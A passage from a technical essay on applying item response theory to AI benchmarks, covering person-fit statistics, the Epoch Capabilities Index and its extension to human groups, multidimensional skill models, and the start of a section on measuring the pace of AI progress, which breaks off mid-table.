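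The second test taker is typical of people at this skill level. The usual cut-off of −1.96 flags the third and fourth. That cut-off assumes that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, but *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a proof by Snijders that it doesn't generally do so when skill is estimated. Analysts should therefore use the corrected version of l_z, or simulate answers from the fitted model to find the right cut-off.

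Percent correct doesn't reveal such patterns. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a similar statistic to models on medical questions and found misfitting models at every level of accuracy. It estimated the questions' difficulty from models' answers, so models can misfit even on a scale calibrated on models.

### Chatbots among students

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used person fit to look for students who cheat with chatbots. Their data came from the chemistry test and university entrance exam that Zeinfeld and colleagues later used in their DIF study. They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each and mixed each chatbot's answers with students' answers, so that the chatbot made up 5% of the test takers.

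Each chatbot's answers fitted significantly worse than the students' on both tests, by all four statistics used. The p-values are too small because the significance tests again treat repeated runs of one chatbot as independent test takers. But a real difference in fit is plausible, given the large gaps in both directions that the later study found on the same chemistry test.

When the researchers raised the chatbots' share to 25%, most of the differences stopped being significant. Their statistics take the order of difficulty from everyone in the data, so as the share of chatbots grows, that order moves toward the order of difficulty for chatbots, and the chatbots' answers look more normal. The number of students also fell from 380 to 60, which makes any difference harder to detect. An analyst checking whether a model fits a human scale should therefore calibrate the questions on people alone,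 because adding more models to a joint calibration can hide a misfit.

### Answers that are too predictable

Misfit also occurs in the other direction, as in the table's first row. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) calibrated 14 questions about digital skills on 6,245 South Korean adults, who rated on a four-point scale whether they could do tasks such as sending a file. The study then had the model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics, and scored its answers with the human parameters held fixed.

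On 12 of the 14 questions, infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, well below the expected value of 1, so the answers were much more predictable than the Rasch model implies. The other two questions, about scanning for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other questions, they were 1.8 logits harder for the simulated people than for real ones. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, did not reveal these problems, because it was about 0.94 for the simulated people, almost the same as for real ones. The answers were self-ratings by imaginary people, so the study measures imitation rather than the AI model's own digital skill.

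Simulated students in tests of real skill are also too uniform. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* had eight model configurations each predict a typical student's answers to 15 questions on subtracting fractions 536 times, and scored the answers with parameters from 536 real students. For seven of the eight configurations, the spread of skill was less than 45% of the spread among the students. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of answers, compared with 267 among the students.

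Describing which skills each simulated student had mastered brought the simulated difficulties much closer to the human ones. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated students at four levels of achievement and reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 on 631 NAEP mathematics questions. Such simulations may help examiners try out new questions. But a model that can imitate a student's mistakes when prompted doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes when answering as well as it can, so this agreement doesn't justify using human difficulties to score the model itself.

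### What a skill estimate means when the fit is poor

The fourth test taker in the person-fit table got half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right. The estimated skill is 0, and a typical person with that skill would also get 20 out of 40. But that person would be expected to get 88% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones right, far from the test taker's 50% on each. If the test had contained only the easy questions, the estimate would have been −2, and with only the hard ones it would have been 2. The third test taker, whose misfit is milder, would have received −0.9 and 0.9.

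For these test takers, the estimate depends on the mix of questions, which is the problem that IRT was supposed to solve. The standard error doesn't reflect this dependence and is about 0.49 in all four rows, because it is calculated on the assumption that the response model is correct. Estimating θ separately from the easy and the hard questions, or from different topics, shows how much the result could change on another test. If the estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the analyst should report them separately.

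An AI model can match the score of a student at the 90th percentile on a mathematics exam even if its pattern of right and wrong answers is odd. Saying that it is as good at mathematics as that student also implies that the two would do about equally well on other mathematics questions. Poor fit to the item response model is evidence against that.

Analysts who calibrate a test often remove misfitting test takers or give them less weight, two remedies that *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes. These remedies make sense for careless people in a calibration sample, but they don't help when the misfitting test taker is the AI model the analyst wants to measure.

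Good fit doesn't prove that the human scale is right for a model, because person-fit statistics, like DIF tests, can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question. Person fit is also nearly useless close to a perfect score. If a model gets 39 of 40 questions right, its one mistake can look odd only if the question was easy, and if it gets all 40 right, there is no pattern to check.

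## Scoring people on a scale calibrated on models

An analyst can also take a scale built from models' results and try to place people on it. The best-known such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines models' scores on 41 benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Because the index includes no people, that score doesn't show how the model compares with a person.

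### How the index works

The index treats each benchmark as a single question. The answer is a score between 0 and 1 instead of right or wrong, and the expected score follows the 2PL curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, published as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, the equivalent of a question's discrimination.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The row for 174 follows from the same formula:

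| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | over 99% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark tends to have a shallow slope when its tasks vary widely in difficulty, because models solve a few more of them at each stage of progress. ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty, but it can't distinguish a model at 174 from one at 180.

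The index models the scatter of actual scores around the curve with a beta distribution. Its standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. Near the middle of the curve, the expected score rises by α/4 per ECI point, so a single WeirdML score would give a model's capability with a standard error of about 5 ECI points, and a single ARC-AGI score would give it with a standard error of about 2.

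Scores near 0 or 1 provide much less information about a model's ability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. It then uses all of that model's scores.

Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce a perfect score, so it changes perfect scores to 0.999. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. This is probably because, under the formula with σ = 0.1, recording a perfect score as 0.999 instead of 0.99 strengthens the evidence for an expected score of 98% over one of 95% about fivefold. The difference between those two expected scores corresponds to 4.5 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 12 on WeirdML.

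As with any such model, the data don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI says that an ECI value means nothing on its own but that differences are meaningful, and that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

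Even among models, two with the same index value can score very differently on the same test. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 both had an ECI of 138.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition, the Gemini model scored 73% and the Claude model 40%.

### From least squares to a Bayesian model

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used the same curve. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the parameters that minimized the squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values.

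| | 2025 paper | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Noise | Treated as equal everywhere | Estimated for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| What fixes the scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Error range | The change in one model's capability that raises the loss by 5% | 90% credible interval |
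| Results a model needs | Four benchmarks | Four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |

The index already used the values 130 and 150 in 2025, when it was still fitted by least squares. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the switch to a Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The old error bars had no clear meaning as probabilities. The Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, and the share of sets in which one model is ahead of another is the probability that it is more capable.

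Both versions use benchmark averages, because results on single questions often aren't public. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, although the answers would be the same. Without results on single questions, nobody can use the index's data to check whether particular questions are unusually hard for people or for models.

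### Entering groups of people as if they were models

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to this framework. The lab collected human scores from the literature, sorted them into groups and entered each group as if it were another model. It left 8 of the 38 benchmarks out of the main analysis because people find them easy and models have found them hard. The groups then came out in the expected order:

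| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

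These capabilities are on the 2025 paper's scale, which sets WinoGrande at zero, so they aren't ECI points. Claude 3 Opus was just above the Skilled Generalist, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the Domain Expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The lab concluded that the best models had passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

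With all 38 benchmarks included, the order broke down. The Average Human came out above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

### Why average people came out above experts

The reversal follows from how the index defines difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. ARC-AGI is therefore difficult, although crowd workers get 77% on it. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. On VPCT, which tests intuitions about simple physics in pictures, three volunteers got everything right. Only a very capable model would get such scores, so the fit gives the average person a high capability estimate too.

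The experts get no such boost, because nobody had tested them on the human-easy benchmarks. Restoring those benchmarks adds four scores for the Average Human and none for the Domain Expert.

A small example shows how much depends on who took what. Suppose models find a set of puzzles 3 logits harder than a science exam, so the exam has difficulty 0 and the puzzles have difficulty 3, both with a slope of 1. Average people get 35% on the exam and 85% on the puzzles. Experts are better at both, with 80% and 90%. If we choose the skill at which the expected total equals the actual total, the estimates are:

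| Scores in the data | Average people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam only, for both groups | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Puzzles for average people, exam for experts | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Both tests for average people, exam for experts | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Both tests for both groups | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The third row is closest to the lab's unfiltered data. Average people rank above experts even though they did worse on the only test both groups took.

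The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to fix the problem by filling gaps in the full data with its own extrapolated scores. This moved most of the expert groups back above the Average Human, but the Average Human's estimated capability was still too high. The lab thinks missing data probably explain the remaining error, since it had no scores for average people on hard benchmarks.

Complete data would probably restore the order, as in the last row of the example, but the estimates would still be wrong. A skill of 2.2 implies about 90% on the exam and 30% on the puzzles, whereas average people got 35% and 85%. No single skill value can fit both scores as long as the difficulties come from models. This mismatch is differential item functioning at the level of whole benchmarks, and collecting more human scores would measure it more precisely without removing it.

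People's position on the scale can also change when only the models have changed. If better training made the puzzles 2 logits easier for models relative to the exam, people who still scored 85% on the puzzles would move from 4.7 to 2.7 after recalibration.

### How good are the human scores?

The filtered result is based on 14 human scores, two to four per group. Epoch AI wouldn't give an ECI to a model with so little data. None of the five groups has four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

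Several of the scores are also poor measures of the group they stand for. The Skilled Generalist's 40% on MATH comes from one computer science PhD student. If the skill of such students varies with a standard deviation of 1 logit, one student's 40% is compatible with a group average from about 9% to 83%. The student's score also covers all of MATH's difficulty levels, but the lab entered it for Level 5, the hardest, which makes people look more capable than they are. The same mismatch affects the Top Performer's 90%, from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

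The other half of the Top Performer is the best player of GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. The group's large lead over GPT-5 presumably comes mostly from this geography score, because the best models already get more than 90% on MATH. The lab forecasts that models will reach the Top Performer level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Such a narrow interval is hard to take seriously when two people define the target. (In a later model with four skills instead of one, the lab counts the same medallist as a domain expert.)

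MMLU's creators estimated the Domain Expert's 89.8% rather than measuring it. On GPQA Diamond, the group has two measured scores, 81.2% reported by the benchmark's creators and 69.7% from experts recruited by OpenAI. These scores differ by 0.63 logits, though the two samples should represent the same population.

The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with each other, not a score on the tasks. Its 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems solved by at least one of several teams, totaling 40 people, who worked for four and a half hours with internet access. Accepting any team's solution is like giving a model several attempts and counting the best one. FrontierMath's estimated difficulty may also be too high. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where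 the curve is flat. An overestimate would raise the committee's estimated capability, because the same 35% would imply more capability on a harder benchmark.

The lab acknowledges that its data are sparse and that the original studies differ in sample size, pay, time limits and tools. Better data could fix many of these problems, but the choice of benchmarks would remain a problem.

### Does the filter build in the answer?

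The lab defends the filter on the grounds that people's skills follow a predictable order, unlike models' skills. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, while a model may manage only the chemistry problem. A single scale therefore makes sense only for benchmarks whose order of difficulty is roughly the same for people and models. The lab takes these to be mainly technical and scientific benchmarks. It also published the unfiltered results so readers can see the filter's effect.

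This is a reasonable argument for a narrower claim. Analysts also often drop exam questions that show differential item functioning, and the lab says its result applies only to technical and scientific benchmarks.

But the filter removes only benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models. It keeps those where models may have the advantage, such as MMLU. Crowd workers get 34.5% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that has read textbooks on all 57 MMLU subjects presumably has an advantage that has little to do with its skill at reasoning. Anyone filtering benchmarks by agreement between people and models should consider removing MMLU too, which would leave the Domain Expert with only GPQA Diamond.

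Getting the expected order is also weak evidence that the remaining benchmarks belong on one scale. Any sensible method would reproduce part of that order, because in the raw scores domain experts already beat average people on MMLU and skilled generalists on GPQA Diamond, and the Top Performer beats the Skilled Generalist on MATH. The rest, including the Average Human's place below the Skilled Generalist, depends on using difficulties learned from models to compare scores across benchmarks. If the order had come out wrong, the lab would have had a reason to filter the benchmarks further, as it did with the full set.

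The objection is mostly right about the human ranking, which the filter helped to produce. It is less damaging to the claim that models have passed domain experts on technical benchmarks, because the filter removed none of the experts' scores. That claim depends mainly on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, where one can compare models' scores with the experts' directly, without the index. A more convincing test of the scale would fix the rule for choosing benchmarks in advance, then give the same benchmarks to new samples from each group and see whether the scale predicts their scores.

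### What "expert level" means on this scale

The fit assigns a capability of 2.54 to a test taker who scores 70% to 81% on GPQA Diamond and about 90% on MMLU. A model at 2.54 may not have those scores, because its capability may have been estimated from other benchmarks. It may also fail at puzzles that most people solve, since the main analysis leaves out the benchmarks that would show this.

There may be no individual expert with that capability either. The experts on GPQA Diamond answered questions in their own fields, while a model answers questions in all of them. Skilled people answering questions outside their fields scored 21.9%. If a third of the questions are in an expert's own field, and the expert scores the same as the specialists on those and the same as the outsiders on the rest, the expected score on the whole test is about 42%. The Domain Expert is closer to a panel of specialists,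 each answering the questions in their own field, than to one person.

Relations that hold among models can also fail badly for the human groups. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), with a horizon in minutes of exp(3.69C − 4.58). The lab's scale comes from a slightly different fit, so applying this formula to its groups is only a rough check, but the results are absurd:

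| Group | Time horizon implied by the models' formula |
|---|---|
| Average Human | 5 seconds |
| Skilled Generalist | 3 minutes |
| Domain Expert | 2 hours |
| Top Performer | 3,100 hours |

A capability of 0.55 describes how a model with similar exam scores would do on other work. People with those exam scores do much better on that work, since an average person can complete tasks that take longer than five seconds.

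When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published its results, a reader made the related objection that average people, generalists and experts still have jobs, so in some sense models clearly haven't passed them. The lab replied that it had never claimed models could replace experts, only that they match or exceed experts' accuracy on specific, closed-ended tasks. It added that its baselines came from real experts who took the benchmarks in limited time, which is true of GPQA Diamond but not of the estimated MMLU score. "Scores above specialists on GPQA Diamond" would be more accurate than "expert level", and would also specify which people and which test the comparison involves.

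## Using several skill scores when one does not fit

If a single skill score can't fit people's results on both science exams and picture puzzles, an analyst can estimate a separate skill for each. Multidimensional item response theory gives every test taker several skills and every question a set of weights for how much it draws on each skill. A physics problem with a diagram might draw on both physics knowledge and diagram reading. If diagram questions are unusually hard for AI models, a one-skill model would show differential item functioning, but adding a second skill can account for the difficulty.

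### Adding skills or multiplying chances

With two skills, the most common formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the test taker's skills, a₁ and a₂ are the question's weights, and d is the weighted total that gives a 50% chance of a correct answer. This form is compensatory because a high θ₁ can make up for a low θ₂.

The non-compensatory form gives the question a separate difficulty for each skill and multiplies the chances:

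P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003) point out in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* that this product can never exceed the smaller of the two chances. Someone who can't read the diagram will therefore fail the problem, however much physics they know.

Suppose an AI model has a skill of 1.5 in recalling facts and −0.5 in solving puzzles, while a person has −0.5 in recalling facts and 1.5 in solving puzzles. The table adds a third test taker with a skill of 0.5 in both. All difficulties are 0, and the compensatory row gives each skill a weight of 0.5.

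| Kind of question | AI model | Person | Balanced test taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 82% | 38% | 62% |
| Puzzle only | 38% | 82% | 62% |
| Both skills, compensatory | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Both skills, non-compensatory | 31% | 31% | 39% |

On a test with 50 recall questions and 50 puzzles, the AI model and the person would both have an expected score of 60%. A one-skill Rasch fit would put both at 0.4. But if four-fifths of the questions tested recall, the AI model would get 73% and the person 47%, and if four-fifths were puzzles, the scores would be reversed. On questions that need both skills, the two do equally well under either formula, but the balanced test taker does better than both under the non-compensatory one.

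The compensatory form is also ambiguous. We could replace recall and puzzle-solving with their sum and their difference, adjust the weights to match, and predict the same answers. The AI model and the person would then both score 1.0 on "general skill" and differ only on a second skill, with scores of 2 and −2. We can't tell from the answers which description is right. Requiring all weights to be positive rules out some descriptions, and including questions that draw on only one skill also helps.

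### How many skills does a test measure?

Adding skills to a response model never worsens its fit to the same answers, so analysts need other evidence that the extra skills are real. The standard methods for checking this can give conflicting results. Ackerman and colleagues analyzed 6,000 students' answers to a 35-question mathematics test from Alberta. Two reviewers had judged that six of the questions also required spatial ability. Cluster analysis never grouped those six by themselves, and an index of multidimensionality was 0.13, which counts as weak. But the six questions were distinct from the rest in a significance test (p = 0.004). With 6,000 students, even a small second skill can be statistically significant.

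One skill score may be enough when comparing only AI models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, one ability may dominate their results on very different benchmarks. It contrasts them with people, whose test results usually reveal several abilities.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for two planning skills even among AI models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, they tested 11 models, most of them in three ways, on 1,040 planning problems. They interpret one skill as working out which actions are possible and what each would change, and the other as working out which situations can be reached. Larger models were better at the first skill but hardly better at the second.

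Their evidence for two skills is mixed. The non-compensatory model with two skills predicted held-out answers somewhat better than the one-skill model, raising the typical probability assigned to the actual answer from 70% to 72%. They also report that the two-skill model has better AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalize extra parameters. But the published BIC values imply a sample size of nine, and with a sample size of ten or more, the one-skill model would have the better BIC.

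Huang and colleagues also conclude that the skills don't compensate for each other, because a compensatory model with two skills did little better than a model with one. But their compensatory formula gives every skill the same weight on every question, so only the sum of the skills matters, and the model is equivalent to the one-skill model. They didn't test a compensatory model whose weights differ between questions.

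The evidence for what the second skill means is better. When a model was given a complete and correct list of the reachable situations, its estimated second skill rose, while the first showed no clear change. Most studies name a skill from the questions that draw on it and don't test the name this way.

### Quiz players and AI systems in 2024

The best-known comparison of people and AI systems on several skills is CAIMIRA, from *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024). It used more than 300,000 answers from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. The 3,042 questions came from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. Each added clue created a new entry in the data, so many of the 3,042 questions are longer versions of others.

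CAIMIRA's formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ rₖ(θₖ − dₖ)))

where dₖ is the question's difficulty on skill k and rₖ is the share of the question that depends on that skill. The shares add up to 1. CAIMIRA predicts both from the question's text, the answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, so it can handle a new question that nobody has answered. Predictions hardly improved beyond five skills, which Gor and colleagues named after the topics and wording of the questions:

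| Skill | Typical questions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect clues, often about fictional characters, that avoid names | People led, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |
| History and events | Links between events, people and places | Larger language models often beat people |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from the sciences | People and large language models both did well |
| Cultural records | Well-known facts about authors, artists and leaders | Relatively easy |
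| Complex semantics | Intricate sentences about popular events | Search systems found the right documents, but many language models couldn't answer |

These results are from 2024 and don't show where people lead now, because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Part of the human lead may also come from voting. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined the 155 players into 20 "human agents", made up of five individuals and 15 groups of five, ten or 15 players. If several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority decided. Gor and colleagues report that people surpass GPT-4 Turbo on abductive recall, but that GPT-4 Turbo matches individual players on complex questions of this type.

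The scoring of clues probably also overstates people's skill. A player chooses when to answer, while the AI systems answer after every clue. If a player answers correctly after the third clue, later clues also count as correct, but the first two are left blank. If the player answers wrongly, the earlier clues count as wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 players answer correctly after the first clue, 60 answer correctly later, and 30 answer wrongly. The first clue then has 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, a success rate of 25%, although only 10% of the players showed that they knew the answer by then. The hardest abductive questions mostly consist of a single clue, so this bias could matter most on the questions where people appear strongest.

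Other biases favor the AI systems. The questions had been public since 2011, so the language models may have seen them in training. Most of the search systems got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in up to ten retrieved documents, which is easier than giving the answer. CAIMIRA can represent these differences as skills, but it can't remove them.

### Four skills for people and models

When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included every benchmark in its single scale, average people came out above experts. It said at the time that it wanted to add more skills. In September 2026 it published a compensatory model with four, fitted to an expanded set of benchmark scores with nine human groups entered as test takers. The lab named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

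| Skill | Defining benchmarks | Best AI models, in the main solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, WMDP and FrontierMath (science and mathematics) | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
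| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ | Below people, but the newest models never took these tests |

The four-skill model predicts left-out scores much better than a single skill does. But only 6% of the table of test takers and benchmarks is filled, so the model has to estimate four skills from about six scores for the average test taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of skills, so the lab added two assumptions.

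One assumption is that the human groups have a fixed order. For example, domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee at least as good as its members. The other is that each release in a family of AI models, such as Claude Opus, tends to be better than the one before. Strong contrary data can override the second assumption but not the first.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, but four runs placed the human groups on average 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs, the best AI models still score lower than average people on Fluid Intelligence and are close to passing every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split may only reflect where the runs happened to start,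 so it can't be read as a probability.

### What the imposed orderings contribute

The fixed order always places experts above average people, so that ranking is no longer a finding. How much this matters varies by skill.

The model must place domain experts at least as high as skilled generalists. This assumption matters a great deal on Fluid Intelligence, because none of the expert groups has a score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. Skilled generalists scored 98% on ARC-AGI. Other benchmarks may also draw on this skill, so the experts' position may not come entirely from the assumption. Still, the claim that experts lead AI models on abstract puzzles is mostly inferred from generalists' scores. It's a sensible guess, but testing a few dozen experts on ARC-AGI-2 would give better evidence.

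The orderings matter least for Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, where the raw scores support the same conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, the best AI model scores 94.6% and the domain experts 81.2%. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the scores are 80.9% and 43.3%. The human groups' scores on this skill also hardly change between the two solutions. However, the item response model puts every AI model since 2023 above the human groups, which the lab attributes more to breadth of recall than to doing science.

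Agentic Capabilities has the weakest human data. None of its three defining benchmarks has a human score, so the human groups' positions depend on a few results from other tests, such as OSWorld, a test of computer use. Specifying which groups should be ahead of others can't make up for this, because their order doesn't show how far any of them are from the AI models.

The lab tested how well the statistical model predicts left-out scores with and without the assumptions. The human ordering alone made no measurable difference, and predictions improved only after the lab added the assumption about model families. Only about 50 of the scores come from people, so this isn't evidence against the human ordering, but it does mean that the ordering rests on common sense, not on the data. The drawback of the family assumption is that the statistical model rates a new AI model with few scores higher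 partly because it is new, which makes progress over time look more certain than the scores alone would.

### Mapping which models succeed on which questions

A latent-space model describes differences between test takers without dividing ability into named skills. It places test takers and questions on a map, and a test taker does better on questions that are nearby:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − distance

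Here θ is the test taker's overall level and β is the question's easiness. A different position on the map helps on some questions and hurts on others, so unlike a higher skill, it isn't better or worse in itself.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a map in two dimensions to 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The questions often grouped by their correct answer. On a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, scoring 49%. Another did the reverse and scored 51%. The data don't include the models' answers, but always giving the same answer would produce this pattern. An extra dimension can therefore reflect answering habits instead of a skill.

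Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's results depended on which answer was correct, and ranked the models with and without that effect. A version of Phi-3 Mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answered 3,239 correctly. On 2,158 questions, only one of the two was right. Removing the estimated effect moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the Llama model from 344th to 97th.

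The evidence does not support treating the new ranking as the true one. When the researchers let the answer effect differ from task to task, the two models ranked 615th and 229th. In a separate test of 17 models, they scored the same questions by the probability of the option letter and by the probability of the option's text. They then removed the estimated effect of the letters from the letter-based ranking. If this had removed a bias toward certain letters, the ranking should have moved closer to the text-based one, but the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

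The overall level θ is also hard to interpret. The DeepSeek model's θ is 4.5 logits higher than the Phi model's, although their scores are almost equal. About half of that gap offsets the DeepSeek model's greater average distance from the questions on the map, and most of the rest offsets its less favorable answer effect. Ranking models by θ alone would therefore be badly misleading. Still, in a sample of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of held-out answers, even after accounting for tasks and correct answers.

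The study included no people. Adding them could show which questions favor people and which favor AI models, if both groups answered enough of the same questions. But the map wouldn't establish how skilled people are overall, because a person with a high θ who is far from every question can have nearly the same predicted results as someone with a lower θ who is closer.

### What extra skills cost

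Each additional skill score needs its own questions. If a person's 40 questions measure four separate skills, ten each, the standard error of each skill score is at best 0.63 logits, twice what it would be if all 40 measured one skill. Linking also becomes harder because each skill has its own arbitrary zero. Twenty shared recall questions don't help compare people and AI models on puzzles, so the two groups need shared questions for every skill.

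When there are few human answers, it is usually safer to choose the skills in advance than to let the software find them. An analyst can write a set of recall questions and a set of puzzles, give both to people and models, and fit a one-skill model to each set. This doesn't allow for questions that need both skills, but the names of the skills come from the design of the test.

Scores on several skills also don't always show which side is better overall. If one side leads on every skill, it comes out ahead for any positive weights on the skills. In the recall and puzzle example, neither side leads on both, so the winner depends on the weights, and the answers alone can't determine what those should be. For a claim about a particular job, the analyst should base the weights on the mix of skills the job needs and choose them before seeing the scores. Averaging can also be wrong if the job needs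 both skills at once, because the balanced test taker is better at such a job than either specialist, despite leading on neither skill.

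## Adjusted scores in claims about the pace of progress and dangerous capability

Companies also use skill estimates to judge how fast their models are improving. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Checking for a doubling requires a scale on which a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, which ranking models does not require.

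### How Anthropic measured the pace

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, introduced a measure adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits a logistic curve to each benchmark's scores. The adapted measure, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), adds Anthropic's own unpublished benchmarks. The fit used about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

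Few models and few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. The weak link matters little for the trend among Anthropic's own models if Anthropic ran many of the same internal benchmarks on all of them. It matters more for comparisons with other developers' models, because an error in the link moves all of those models' scores up or down together.

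To measure the pace, Anthropic takes each model's best configuration and keeps only the models that set a new record. It picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Three choices of breakpoint gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, lists the slopes behind the lowest and the highest:

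| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, AECI points a year | Later slope, AECI points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
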